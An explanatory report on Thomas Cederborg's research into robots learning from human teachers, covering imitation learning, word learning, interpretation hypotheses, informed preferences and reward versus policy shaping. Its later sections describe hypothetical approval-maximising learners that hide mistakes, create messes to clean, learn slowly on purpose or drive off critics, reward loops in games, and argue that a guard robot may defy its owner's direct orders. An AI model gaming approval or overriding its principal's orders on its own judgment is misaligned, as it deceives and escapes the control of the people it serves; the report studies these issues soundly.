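# Thomas Cederborg's research on robots and agents that learn from human teachers

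## Learning movements and words by imitation

Thomas Cederborg is an artificial intelligence researcher whose academic papers, published between 2010 and 2017, are about machines that try to work out what a person wants them to do. People give these machines evidence in many ways, such as performing the task themselves, talking, or pressing a button marked "good" or "bad". Every program that learns from this evidence is built on some assumption about what the evidence means. A robot that copies a person's movements, for instance, is built on the assumption that the person did what they want the robot to do. A recurring idea in Cederborg's work is that such assumptions can be wrong, and that researchers can test them and replace them with better ones. He now writes about AI alignment, particularly about which goals would be safe to give to a very powerful AI.

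Cederborg studied physics as an undergraduate, then did a doctorate at Inria, the French national institute for research in computer science. He worked in Flowers, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's group in Bordeaux, which builds robots that learn and develop somewhat like children. According to an Inria activity report, his doctorate ran from 2009 to 2013. He then took a postdoctoral post at Georgia Tech, where he worked with the machine-learning researcher Charles Isbell and the roboticist Andrea Thomaz on how people use feedback buttons. He still gave Georgia Tech as his affiliation in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (2017), a survey of the field.

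### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A robot that cleans an apartment must choose at every moment what to do, such as roll forward, lift a cup or stop, based on what its cameras and touch sensors register. The rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, or with what probability, is called its *policy*, and teaching the robot means changing that policy.

The owner, or *teacher*, might teach the robot by example. She carries a cup from the table to the sink, and the robot, or *learner*, tries to use one or more such *demonstrations* to learn a policy that also works for other cups on other tables. Roboticists call this imitation learning or programming by demonstration.

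*Reinforcement learning* needs no examples. The learner tries actions, receives numbers that rate the results, and adjusts its policy to maximise the total of these numbers over time. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the numbers, called the *reward function*. This is difficult because the robot can compute a reward only from what its sensors measure, and no sensor measures whether the apartment is clean in the sense the owner has in mind. A programmer would have to use a substitute, such as the number of objects the camera detects lying about. The robot could then earn as much reward by pushing the cups under the sofa as by washing them.

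For this reason, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism*, treat a reward function over a robot's sensors as an approximation that the learner makes, "not something to be maximized". Cederborg points out that even a known task in a known environment can be hard to express as a reward over inputs and outputs. A manufacturer that ships the same robot to many households also cannot know in advance what each owner will want from it.

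With a demonstration, the programmer doesn't have to write down the goal, but the learner still has to work out what the demonstration was meant to show. Cederborg's first papers study this problem in a much simpler setting than an apartment.

### Imitating several movements from unlabelled examples

By 2010, Gaussian mixture regression was a popular way to teach robots movements, and Sylvain Calinon and colleagues had used it in a series of robot experiments. The program describes the recorded movements with a set of Gaussians, which one can picture as elliptical clouds of probability. The space they lie in includes both the *state* (the positions of the hand and the objects) and the *action* (the hand's speed and direction). Given a state, the program computes the velocity that best fits it.

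The technique works well for one task but is awkward for several. A programmer has to choose the number of Gaussians, and a new task usually requires adding more and refitting the whole model. Somebody also has to tell the robot that a new task has begun. In *Incremental Local Online Gaussian Mixture Regression for Imitation Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Cederborg, Li and colleagues (2010) wanted to let a teacher switch between tasks in any order without announcing the change. The teacher arranges the scene and demonstrates what should happen in a scene of that kind. Few people had tried this. Cederborg and Oudeyer mention exceptions including a robot that learned two ping-pong swings from unlabelled demonstrations.

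The trick in the 2010 method is to postpone the modelling until the robot has to move:

1. During a demonstration the program records points, each of which pairs a state with the velocity of the teacher's movement in that state. Points from all demonstrations of all tasks go into one database, without labels, in a structure that allows fast searching.
2. When the robot has to act, the program takes the current state and retrieves the *N* recorded points nearest to it.
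3. It fits *M* Gaussians, typically two or three, to those points alone. The fitting procedure, expectation maximisation, alternates between estimating which Gaussian produced which point and adjusting the Gaussians to suit the estimate.
4. From the fitted Gaussians it computes a velocity.
5. It moves the hand at that velocity for a short time step, then returns to step 2 with the new state.

Step 4 is ordinary regression. Write $\mu_i$ for the centre of Gaussian $i$ and $\Sigma_i$ for its covariance matrix, which records how the quantities vary together; the superscripts $x$ and $v$ pick out the parts that concern state and velocity. For a current state $x$, Gaussian $i$ yields the guess

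$$\hat v_i(x) = \mu_i^{v} + \Sigma_i^{vx}\,(\Sigma_i^{xx})^{-1}\,(x-\mu_i^{x}).$$

This is the Gaussian's average velocity plus a correction for how far the current state lies from its average state. The program then blends the guesses,

$$\hat v(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} h_i(x)\,\hat v_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the probability that Gaussian $i$, rather than one of the others, produced a state like $x$.

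The program permanently stores only the database, so adding a new demonstration takes almost no computation. The program adds the points and can use them at the next step. *N* and *M* stay the same however many tasks the teacher introduces. To check whether such a local method loses accuracy, Cederborg and colleagues ran it on a standard benchmark from a real robot arm, where the program must predict the torque at a joint from 21 measurements of the arm's position, velocity and acceleration. They show results only for the first joint. With 44,484 training examples in memory, 200 neighbours and two Gaussians, the method was nearly as accurate as the best of the five rival methods and slightly more accurate than ordinary Gaussian mixture regression. One prediction took about ten milliseconds on a laptop.

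Which points the program retrieves as nearest in step 2 depends on the coordinate system. For example, the task may be to draw an S that begins wherever the hand is. If the program measures the hand's position from the robot's body, a point halfway along one S may lie beside the first point of another S that the teacher began lower down. The retrieved points then come from different parts of the letter and give conflicting directions. If the program measures from the hand's starting position instead, the demonstrations overlap.

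Cederborg and colleagues call a choice of coordinates a *framing*, and they note that each choice amounts to an assumption about which features of the scene the task depends on. Their program keeps three framings in play: hand relative to its starting position, hand relative to the robot, and hand relative to the object. (Each also includes the object's position relative to the robot, which is what keeps the tasks apart.) At every time step the program runs steps 2 to 4 once per framing and obtains three velocities. It then checks how well each local model predicts the directions of the very points that went into it. With $E_f$ as the total angular error in framing $f$, the weight of that framing's velocity is

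$$w_f=\frac{1}{0.001+E_f},$$

and the hand moves at the weighted average. In a wrong framing the neighbouring points head off in different directions, two or three Gaussians cannot fit them all, and the weight falls. It would be better to test each framing on a whole demonstration that the program had not used, but with unlabelled demonstrations there was no such test set to be had.

The experiment took place in a simulated flat world with one hand and one object. The object's corner determined which movement the robot should make, a rule that the robot had to discover:

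| Object's corner | Movement | Coordinates that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Move the hand to the object | Hand relative to object |
| Upper right | Draw an S | Hand relative to starting position |
| Lower left | Circle the object | Hand relative to object |
| Lower right | Trace a large rounded square | Hand relative to robot |

The teacher drew five demonstrations of each movement with a computer mouse. The exact starting point and the object's place within its corner varied at random. The simulated hand then reproduced all four movements, and adding demonstrations of other tasks did not generally make it perform worse. It mostly coped with starting points outside the area where the demonstrations had begun, though it sometimes behaved oddly on the way to the object and drew a few S shapes without a proper last turn. Ten attempts at the S with framings were better on the whole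 than ten by a version that used all the coordinates together, though both had trouble with the second half of the letter. These are judgements by eye from drawn trajectories, and the experiment produced no success rate.

One failure came from the choice of demonstrations. Cederborg and colleagues gave the learner only two demonstrations of the S. When the two happened to look alike in two framings, the learner could not tell which was right, and its attempts were worse. A pair that looked alike only in the right framing gave better results. The variety of demonstrations therefore matters more than their number. For every wrong framing, the teacher must supply at least one pair that looks different in it. People seldom need this much help, because they have background knowledge that the robot lacks. Somebody who sees a hand move around a coffee mug will not conclude that the task is to draw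 a circle 50 centimetres to the right of the computer. For the robot to rule this out, the teacher has to move the mug and demonstrate again.

### Gavagai, in words and in movements

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a puzzle much like the one about the mug. A linguist is among speakers of an unknown language when a rabbit runs past and one of them says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "animal", "white", "something is running" or, in one of Quine's stranger suggestions, a collection of rabbit parts. Pointing at the rabbit does not settle which meaning is right, because the speaker would also be pointing at its parts. Psychologists who study how children learn words have worried about the problem ever since.

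In a 2013 journal article, *From Language to Motor Gavagai*, Cederborg and Oudeyer argued that imitating motor skills poses the same kind of ambiguity. The S experiment is a small example, since each demonstration is consistent with three accounts of what the teacher was doing. Goals add to the ambiguity. In *Learning Words by Imitating*, Cederborg and Oudeyer use an example from the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues, in which one physical movement may count as giving, lending, selling or getting rid of an object, depending on what the person intends.

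An imitator can be unsure what to copy even when a movement involves no object and has no hidden purpose. Cederborg and Oudeyer give the example of a small child imitating a large adult's clap. Because the child has shorter arms, the child cannot match both the angles of the adult's arms and the distance the adult's hands travel. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. The 2010 experiment avoided it because the teacher moved the robot's own simulated hand.

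If the two problems are alike, a method for one might work for the other. Cederborg and Oudeyer proposed an early version of this idea in a 2010 preprint, *Imitation learning of motor primitives and language bootstrapping in robots*, which Cederborg later withdrew. The evidence for the results comes from the papers and thesis that followed.

### Words as part of the scene

In the 2010 experiment, the right movement depended on where an object was. The word-learning experiments extend this to a scene with two people. One of them, the *interactant*, may say a word or make a hand sign, and the other, the teacher, responds with an action. The learner watches several such episodes, then faces the interactant and has to respond as the teacher would have. The interactant's behaviour is part of the scene, just as the object's position is, and learning a word here means responding to it as the teacher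 does.

The learner receives very little help. Between them, the chapter and Cederborg's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Approach to Social Learning* (2013), describe a learner to whom nobody tells

- how many tasks there are, or which demonstrations belong to the same task;
- whether the teacher was responding to the interactant or to something else, such as the position of an object;
- whether people in this world communicate by speech, by hand signs or at all;
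- how many different words there are, and how often each of them occurred.

The first of the four imitation experiments in the thesis is the one with the four corners. In two of the others, the learner learns linguistic and non-linguistic tasks together. One demonstration might show the right response to an utterance, and the next might show the right response to an object's position. In the second of the three experiments that Cederborg and Oudeyer report in the chapter, the learner acquires spoken words and sign language words at the same time. Some of the responses are also communicative. The teacher answers speech with a hand sign, or makes a hand sign that describes the surroundings, and the learner copies it like any other movement. The program treats all channels alike, so the learner has to find out from the demonstrations which channel carries the message.

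The remaining experiment adds a rudimentary grammar and an action that nobody can see. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2011), in *Imitating Operations On Internal Cognitive Structures for Language Aquisition*, place three objects at random positions. The interactant makes two hand signs in a row, the first to ask the teacher to attend to a particular object and the second to ask for a type of movement, such as a circle around the object the teacher is attending to. The learner observes the signs and the movement but not the teacher's attention, and it does not initially know that the first sign specifies the object and the second the movement.

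The program first groups the recorded hand paths by similarity to determine how many types of movement the teacher has shown. It then infers which object the teacher attended to in each demonstration, which is possible because the path depends on that object. For example, when the teacher circles the second object, the path is centred on that object rather than the first. Once the program has an object and a movement type for every demonstration, it can look for the signs that went with them to work out how many signs there are and what each position in the sequence is for.

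The design allowed nine combinations of signs. The teacher demonstrated six, and the learner then responded to all nine in 36 attempts. It handled the three new combinations as well as the six familiar ones. A program that had memorised whole pairs of signs would have had no response to the new pairs, so the result is evidence that this one had learned what each sign contributed. Cederborg and Oudeyer state two conditions for the inference about attention to work. The hidden operation has to be a predictable response to something the learner can observe, and it has to affect the teacher's visible behaviour consistently, so the learner could learn nothing from a teacher who noticed an object but did not act on it.

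### No separate language module

Other researchers had also had robots learn words and actions together, but they commonly treated language and action as two systems and then had to work out how to connect them. This is one form of the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how a symbol inside a machine comes to be about anything outside it. According to Cederborg and Oudeyer, related neural-network experiments had given the learner its words as ready-made symbols. Their own program uses a general procedure for responding to situations, some of which include people who talk, and has no inventory of symbols. They conclude in the chapter that the problem does not arise, since there are no separate language and action systems to connect.

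The thesis gives a second, evolutionary argument for this design. The ability to learn a language is useful to a child who grows up among speakers, so that advantage cannot explain how the first speakers arose. A general ability to imitate and an ability to guess what others intend would both have been useful before anybody spoke. Cederborg argues in *A Formal Approach to Social Learning* that these abilities, together with a tendency to adopt normative rules ("this is how one does it"), could have produced language without a special faculty for acquiring it.

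The experiments support only the more modest claim that one mechanism can handle a few signs and movements alongside tasks unrelated to language. That is enough to refute the view that a robot must have a dedicated language system to get started, but it cannot show that human children lack one. The words in the experiments are also close to verbs and commands, which call for an immediate response. It is less clear what the learner should imitate when somebody remarks that it rained last Tuesday, and the grounding problem may well return for sentences of that kind.

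The experiments were also much simpler than real-world settings. In the two-sign experiment, a simulated robot could move its hand in any direction, and a computer mouse recorded both the signs and the demonstrations. Cederborg and Oudeyer thought a motion-sensing camera would have worked equally well. The program received each hand sign as a point in a three-dimensional space, so it didn't have to extract signs from video images. In the four-corner experiment, the programmers kept the four regions for the object well apart and supplied the three candidate framings, one of which was right for every task. The learner resolved a real ambiguity, but only had to choose among those three framings.

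In all these experiments, the learner treats the teacher's response as appropriate and only has to work out what the teacher was responding to. Under this assumption, a robot that watched a clumsy teacher knock over a coffee mug would learn that knocking it over was an appropriate response. Cederborg and Oudeyer dropped the assumption in the theoretical part of the thesis and in the 2014 article, where the teacher may be mistaken, clumsy or badly informed.

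## Inferring what a teacher wants

By 2011 Cederborg and Oudeyer had already worked with Manuel Lopes, a colleague in the Flowers group, to build a program that did not know in advance how to interpret its teacher. The program, described in *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (2011), had to learn the task and how the teacher gave feedback on it at the same time.

The learner had to pick up an object and take it to a particular place, but it wasn't told which object or which place. It could move up, down, left or right, pick something up, or release it. After each attempt, the teacher could respond with a symbol that stood for a word or a gesture. The learner was given the meanings of eight symbols but not of the eight others the teacher used. It also wasn't told the teacher's style of feedback. Some people judge the last action ("good robot", "no"), some name the action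 they want ("go left"), and some mix the two.

The program relied on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which turns ordinary reinforcement learning around: it looks for a reward function that would explain what the teacher does. Because teachers make mistakes, the usual probabilistic version assumes only that they choose better actions more often. The chance that a teacher picks action $a$ in state $x$ is

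$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{\eta Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta Q(x,b)}},$$

where $Q(x,a)$ is the total future reward one can expect after that action, and a larger $\eta$ means a more reliable teacher.

A guess about the task also helps a robot interpret unknown words. Suppose the task is to move the first object, and the teacher names the actions she wants. A new word that occurs only when the robot should grasp that object probably means "grasp it". If the guess is wrong, the word may turn up at moments that have little in common, which is a reason to doubt the guess.

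In computer experiments, the program learned the task, the teacher's style and some of the unknown symbols from noisy and ambiguous feedback. Training took less time when the program chose actions that would reduce its uncertainty. However, it needed the known symbols to get started, as Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues point out in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014). Researchers including Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer later removed that requirement and extended the approach to brain signals recorded by EEG.

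### Two unknowns

In the 2014 article *A social learning formalism*, Cederborg and Oudeyer widened the problem from a short list of symbols to anything that carries evidence of what a teacher wants, which they call an *information source*. Examples include demonstrations, speech, facial expressions, gaze, EEG readings, button presses and a reward function that a programmer has written. A teacher may be unaware of producing some of this information, so the learner cannot treat all of it as a deliberate message.

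The learner can test assumptions, called *interpretation hypotheses*, about how a source of information relates to what the teacher wants. Suppose the teacher scores the robot's last action using a plus button and a minus button, each with a volume control. She might be comparing that action with the best possible action, or with the robot's previous seven actions. If the robot repeats an action in the same situation, the first hypothesis predicts the same score each time, while the second predicts that the score will change with the robot's recent performance.

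Cederborg and Oudeyer start with an artificial world and move toward a real household in seven steps. In the first step, the learner and the teacher both see the whole world perfectly. The teacher has a *utility function*, $u^*$, which assigns a number to every pair of world state and learner action, taking all future consequences into account. The learner cannot see $u^*$, but it knows the prior probability of each candidate function. It also knows $\Omega$, the process that generates the teacher's signals from the current situation, the history of the interaction and the teacher's utility function, possibly with some randomness. For example, $\Omega$ might be "the teacher demonstrates perfectly 80 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise".

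When the learner observes a signal $f$, it can then apply Bayes' rule to each candidate $u$ (the situation and history are left out of the notation here):

$$P(u\mid f)=\frac{P(u)\,P(f\mid u,\Omega)}{\sum_{u'}P(u')\,P(f\mid u',\Omega)}.$$

A candidate gains probability if it predicted the signal better than the other candidates did. The learner finally chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under these probabilities, and the learner's score is that policy's actual average utility under $u^*$.

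In step two $\Omega$ is unknown as well. The learner has several candidates for it and knows their prior probabilities, so it updates on pairs:

$$P(u,\Omega\mid f)\propto P(u)\,P(\Omega)\,P(f\mid u,\Omega).$$

The learner finds the probability of a utility function by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. It finds the probability of each candidate $\Omega$ in the same way.

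An example invented for this report shows how the two beliefs affect each other. A robot can do A or B. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be good. The teacher's button press means either approval (prior probability 0.8) or encouragement after a failure (0.2). The robot does A, and the teacher presses the button. If she uses the button for approval, the probability of a press is 0.9 when A is good and 0.1 when it is bad. If she uses it for encouragement, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Later she gives a demonstration that is nine times as likely if B is good as if A is, whatever her button means.

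| Good action and meaning of the press | At the start | After the press | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approval | 0.400 | 0.720 | 0.247 |
| B, approval | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.247 |
| A, encouragement | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| B, encouragement | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.493 |

For the first row, the calculation after the press is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The four products add up to 0.5, and dividing by that total gives 0.72. Belief that A is good rises to 0.76, while the probability of encouragement stays at 0.20, because a press was equally likely overall under either meaning. The demonstration then raises belief in B to 0.74. It also raises the probability of encouragement to 0.51, although the teacher has not touched the button again, because if A was probably a mistake, the earlier press was probably not praise.

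A learner with a fixed belief that presses mean approval would have raised its estimate for A to 0.9 after the press and lowered it back to 0.5 after the demonstration. It would then have no basis for choosing an action and no way to discover that it had misread the button.

(Two of the article's printed equations appear to multiply by a prior twice. In this example, that would cut the probability of encouragement to about 0.06 after the first press, on no evidence. The text around the equations describes the ordinary rule used here.)

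With many possible tasks and teachers, the exact sums and integrals soon become impossible to compute. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore sketch approximations that alternate between guesses about the task and guesses about the teacher, like the fitting procedure in the 2010 imitation program. One treats a teacher as a mixture of habits, such as demonstrating again after a failed attempt, praising progress, punishing the robot for breaking something, or pressing the plus button because the robot looks sad. The learner estimates which habit produced each signal and can ignore presses that were probably meant to cheer it up.

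The same procedure lets the learner reinterpret old data. Suppose a teacher says "good robot" when a basketball lands near the hoop. If the learner later works out that only shots through the hoop matter to her, it can conclude that she was praising an improvement on earlier attempts.

### From a visible world to a real person

In the first two steps, the learner has a fixed set of data. In step three, it can choose actions to learn from the teacher's response, much as a robot mapping a building can drive to a room it is unsure about. For example, it can repeat an action to find out whether the teacher rewards progress. Finding the most informative action exactly is again intractable, and crude substitutes can go wrong. A learner that sought out surprising observations, for instance, could get stuck in front of a television showing static.

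In step four, the teacher no longer has a perfect view of what happens. Her signals now depend on what she believes has happened, so the learner has to estimate what she can see, for instance from a camera image of her face and the objects in her line of sight. Her utility function can also cover her own beliefs, so she may want the dust to be gone, want to believe that it is gone, or both.

In step five the learner, too, loses its perfect view and has to work from sensor readings. In step six it doesn't know in advance how common each kind of teacher is. The learner can start with rough assumptions and improve them, especially if it has records of several teachers.

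Step seven removes $u^*$, since real people do not have a complete utility function. This hardly affects the learner, which never had access to $u^*$, but it makes a great difference to the experimenter, who no longer has, even in principle, a number that measures how well the learner has done.

By step seven, an interpretation hypothesis is a rule that turns sensor readings into changes of policy. A learning algorithm is also such a rule, so Cederborg and Oudeyer conclude that existing learning algorithms are themselves interpretation hypotheses. One algorithm may be based on the assumption that the teacher scores results, and another on the assumption that she scores how close the robot's behaviour is to good behaviour. A robot that has mastered a simple task in some other way can search its records for actions that were almost right but ended badly. The teacher's scores for those actions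 are evidence about which algorithm to use next.

A learner can use a source of information it understands to help interpret one it doesn't. Suppose that 90 percent of a teacher's evaluations are correct, and the other 10 percent are wrong because something blocked her view of an object. With enough data, the learner can master the task despite the errors. It can then identify the wrong evaluations and look for the visual cues that accompanied them. On the next task, it can discount her feedback when those cues appear.

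### Informed preferences

Without $u^*$, Cederborg and Oudeyer needed another definition of success. The teacher's own reaction was unsuitable. She may be pleased with a clean apartment only because she doesn't know the cleaning kept the neighbours awake. Their definition has three parts.

- For a particular choice the learner faces, $\Sigma$ is the set of everything the teacher does not know but would consider relevant if she were aware of it. It can include facts, concepts, strategies she has not thought of, and corrections of her misunderstandings.
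- The *informed version* of the teacher is the person she would be if she acquired everything in $\Sigma$.
- Her *informed preferences* are that person's ranking of the learner's available actions by how good they would be for the actual, uninformed teacher.

What belongs in $\Sigma$ depends on what the teacher cares about. Suppose a robot sweeps dust under the rug, and the teacher, who did not see it, is happy with the result. If she wants a clean apartment, the dust belongs in $\Sigma$ and the robot has done badly. But the dust may be irrelevant if she wants the place to look presentable before her guests arrive.

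A robot that is unsure what its teacher wants can sweep the dust under the rug while she is watching and see how she reacts. A robot built to maximise approval would have reason to wait until she looked away. In his 2017 survey, Cederborg returns to this example and notes that strategies like the first robot's are hard to find if one defines the problem as getting positive evaluations.

The article's longest example shows that informed preferences can conflict with direct orders. Steve has bought an expensive robot to guard a building. He expects a man named Bill to break in, and he wants revenge in the form of video that will convict Bill. One night a masked person, clearly much taller than Bill, drives a truck through the door and starts loading it. The robot hides, sets off the alarm and sends Steve live video. Steve orders it to get a picture of Bill's face, gives it a huge negative score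 for hiding, and tells it to move forward. If it obeys, the burglar will see the robot and may well steal it.

Steve has not realised that the burglar isn't Bill. If he would consider that fact and the risk of theft relevant, both belong in $\Sigma$. If nothing else belongs there, and an informed Steve would judge it best for the actual Steve that the robot stay hidden, then the robot should stay hidden.

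Cederborg and Oudeyer use an informed version of Steve only to judge what is best for the actual Steve. A simpler rule, that the robot do whatever Steve would want if he were informed and in the same situation, fails when they change one detail. Suppose the robot does not routinely record video, so Steve may never find out that the burglar was someone else unless the robot moves. Learning this could matter more to him than the price of the robot. An informed Steve already knows it, so for himself he would just want to save the robot. A robot following the simpler rule would therefore never have a reason to tell the actual Steve anything.

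### Can a learner aim at this?

Nobody can observe what Steve would judge if he were informed, so a learner can never be certain that it has succeeded. Cederborg and Oudeyer reply that observability is a matter of degree. A robot can choose actions that make success easier to check, as the robot in the dust example did, and researchers can choose experiments with the same aim. They also argue that a clearly defined success criterion only moves the uncertainty to whether the criterion was a good one. A robot that minimised dust by burning the building down would have no reason to correct the problem, because it would have met its criterion.

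They concede that the inference is intractable. In one of their scenarios, the robot should move forward because its wheel would crush a butterfly that would otherwise distract Steve while he is driving the next day and lead to his death. No robot could work that out, but a robot with any other goal that counts Steve's death as bad would face the same difficulty. It too would have to make its best guess and try to stay in situations it can handle.

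This reply works better for predicting events than for predicting what a fully informed Steve would think. A learner can eventually see whether a car crash happens and improve its predictions. It can't check its guess about Steve in the same way, because no fully informed Steve exists. It can only observe cases in which a real person learns one more fact and changes his mind.

Two different accounts of what a teacher wants and what her signals mean may also predict the same behaviour. In a simple example from Grizou and colleagues, a robot is in a T-shaped world, and the teacher wants it to go to one end of the crossbar. She marks each move as correct or incorrect, but the robot does not know which signal is which. If it only moves left and right along the crossbar, it cannot distinguish a teacher who wants the left end from one who wants the right end and uses the signals the other way round.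 Moves up and down the stem help, because going up is correct in both cases. Once the robot combines the feedback on both kinds of move, the signals have a consistent meaning under only one account.

Cederborg and Oudeyer recommend such active tests where they are possible. But some rival accounts make the same predictions about every signal the learner could receive. In those cases, they say, the learner can do no better than weight the accounts by their prior probabilities and choose the action with the highest average utility. The weights then depend on the programmers' initial assumptions, which further teaching cannot correct if they are wrong.

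Cederborg argues in the survey that no hypothesis a program can represent will describe a real person completely, and that standard protections against overconfidence fail if they depend on one of the hypotheses being true. He adds that some wrong interpretations are still much better than others. Similarly, according to the 2014 article, a program that detects some failed demonstrations will learn better than one that treats every demonstration as a success.

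The word "informed" raises the hardest problem. If Steve understood the cognitive science of why he wants revenge, he might stop wanting it. If he understood the effects of overcrowded prisons, he might not want Bill in one. Cederborg and Oudeyer accept that such changes of mind can count, but they argue on practical grounds that a robot should not act on hypotheses of this kind, because people can invent them in favour of any decision and the robot cannot test most of them.

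That may keep a robot from doing anything strange on Steve's behalf, but it does not explain why the informed Steve should have the final word. The definition gives Steve some protection, since $\Sigma$ includes only knowledge that he would consider relevant, but the Steve who judges an idea's relevance has already absorbed it. The definition also doesn't specify the order in which he learns things, and a different order might give him different values. Proposals in AI alignment to follow people's "extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more, face a similar difficulty.

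The article outlines three algorithms but reports no experiments. The thesis, *A Formal Approach to Social Learning*, includes an example experiment in which a learner estimates a task and the meaning of the teacher's evaluative comments together. Like the 2011 system, the experiment is evidence that joint inference can work, but it does not test whether a machine can identify anyone's informed preferences. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest starting with small additions to existing programs. A robot that learns from demonstrations could discard any demonstration after which the teacher looks disappointed, and one that learns from feedback could change its policy less when an obstacle blocks the teacher's view.

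## What a teacher's approval and silence mean

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot has a plus button and a minus button, and the robot's program maximises the number of plus presses minus the number of minus presses. One might expect such a robot to do what its owner wants. In his 2017 survey, Cederborg lists ways in which it could score well and still fail her:

- It could learn slowly. If she presses plus more often than minus during training and stops once the robot has mastered the task, a slow learner collects more points than a fast one.
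- It could conceal a mistake that she would have punished.
- It could secretly make a mess and earn points by cleaning it up.
- If she is a harsh critic, it could make itself so unpleasant to deal with that she gives up teaching it.

Cederborg suggests that designers consider how they would react to one of these tricks. Designers who would admire it may have wanted a machine that collects good evaluations. But if they would call it a failure, they wanted a machine that does what the teacher wants, and they have probably made a wrong assumption about what the teacher's button presses mean.

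Cederborg discusses a grasping task in which Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton gave the teacher only a button for negative reward. Without positive rewards, a learner gains nothing by progressing slowly or making messes on purpose, but it would still gain by driving the teacher away.

In the 2014 article, Cederborg and Oudeyer accept that collecting approval can be a good enough approximation if the teacher is well informed, scores the robot's absolute performance rather than its progress, and never tires of scoring. Often the best way to earn approval is to do the task well, and then an ordinary reward-maximising program is enough. They suggest pairing it with a system that checks for situations in which hiding a result would earn more approval, and then switches to other behaviour, but they don't explain how the system would recognise those situations. A learner that treats approval as evidence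 has no reason to hide anything. If it may have broken something, it can call the teacher over, because her score will probably be lower but more accurate.

### How people hand out rewards

Real teachers often don't meet these conditions. In studies that Cederborg reviews, people rewarded more than they punished from the start of training, when the learner was still performing badly. Some rewards were meant as encouragement, and people used the reward button less for this once researchers gave them a separate button for motivating the robot.

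Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people teach as if the learner were collecting rewards. They asked 39 people online to train virtual dogs to walk to a house along a path and keep out of the garden. Each of 24 dogs made a single move, and the participant responded on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Together the moves covered every possible step on a small grid, so the researchers could work out what a dog would earn on any route. One route follows the path for a while, cuts through the garden and returns to the starting point. A dog that walked this loop would end up no closer to the house, yet the responses of 36 of the 39 people added up to a net reward for it, on average +1.20 per lap.

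A dog that cared only about treats could therefore walk in circles forever. To prevent this, the teacher would have to make the punishments cancel the rewards on every possible loop. People did not do this, although 92 percent of them thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it gradually improved. As it improved, people gave smaller rewards for correct steps, which fits the observation that teachers ease off once a learner knows the task. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a net reward. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) later had people train programs that actually learned, including some that maximised reward. They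 again found a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments to communicate which behaviour is correct.

These results are strong evidence against treating approval as something to collect, but weaker evidence for the alternative that approval means "that was the right action". In the experiment with 24 dogs, 17 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but another 17 rewarded any move that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of the second group had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they probably understood it. A learner that took their rewards as judgements on each action would conclude that walking away from the house was fine.

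### Policy shaping

If feedback is a comment on an action, a program can use it to change the probability of that action without changing the reward function. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced such a method. Its co-authors included Isbell and Thomaz, who were later Cederborg's colleagues at Georgia Tech.

The teacher labels some of the learner's actions "right" or "wrong". The program assumes that each label is correct with probability $C$, independently of the others, and that an action is as likely to be good as bad before any labels arrive. Suppose an action in a given state has received $p$ "right" labels and $n$ "wrong" ones. These labels have a probability proportional to $C^p(1-C)^n$ if the action is good and to $(1-C)^pC^n$ if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is good depends only on the difference $\Delta=p-n$:

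$$\Pr_c(a)=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

Meanwhile the learner also gains experience of its own, through an ordinary reinforcement learning method called Q-learning. From the rewards in its environment, such as the points in a game, it estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and it turns these estimates into action probabilities $\Pr_q(a)$. Policy shaping multiplies the two numbers for each action and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

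$$\Pr(a)=\frac{\Pr_q(a)\,\Pr_c(a)}{\sum_b \Pr_q(b)\,\Pr_c(b)}.$$

For example, a learner might have a choice of two actions and a teacher whose labels it assumes to be 70 percent accurate:

| Action | Q-learning alone | Δ | Probability good, from labels | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.40 | +2 | 0.845 | 0.338 | 0.65 |
| Down | 0.60 | −1 | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.35 |

The labels reverse the learner's preference, but further experience can still change it. If $C$ were 0.5, every action would get the same factor and the labels would have no effect.

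*Reward shaping*, the older approach, converts each label into extra reward, such as +100 for "right" and −100 for "wrong", which the learner tries to accumulate along with its other rewards. A badly chosen number can create the loops that Ho and colleagues describe. In Griffith and colleagues' version of the arcade game Frogger, any value above 1 could send the learner into endless loops. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until a ghost chased it away. Policy shaping never adds the label to the total that the learner maximises, so repeating a praised action brings no extra reward. The learner also has no reason to avoid a harsh teacher, who simply provides a lot of information about what not to do.

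Griffith and colleagues compared the methods using a simulated teacher. On their scale, 0 is the performance of the same learner without a teacher and 1 is the maximum possible. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.54 and 0.11 for reward shaping. With labels that were right only 55 percent of the time, reward shaping in Pac-Man fell to −0.47, much worse than having no teacher, while policy shaping stayed at −0.01. But when the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80 percent of the time, reward shaping did slightly better in Pac-Man, scoring 0.17 against 0.13. The comparison favoured policy shaping in that Griffith and colleagues gave its program the teacher's true accuracy, but tuned the size of the extra rewards in reward shaping for a perfect teacher.

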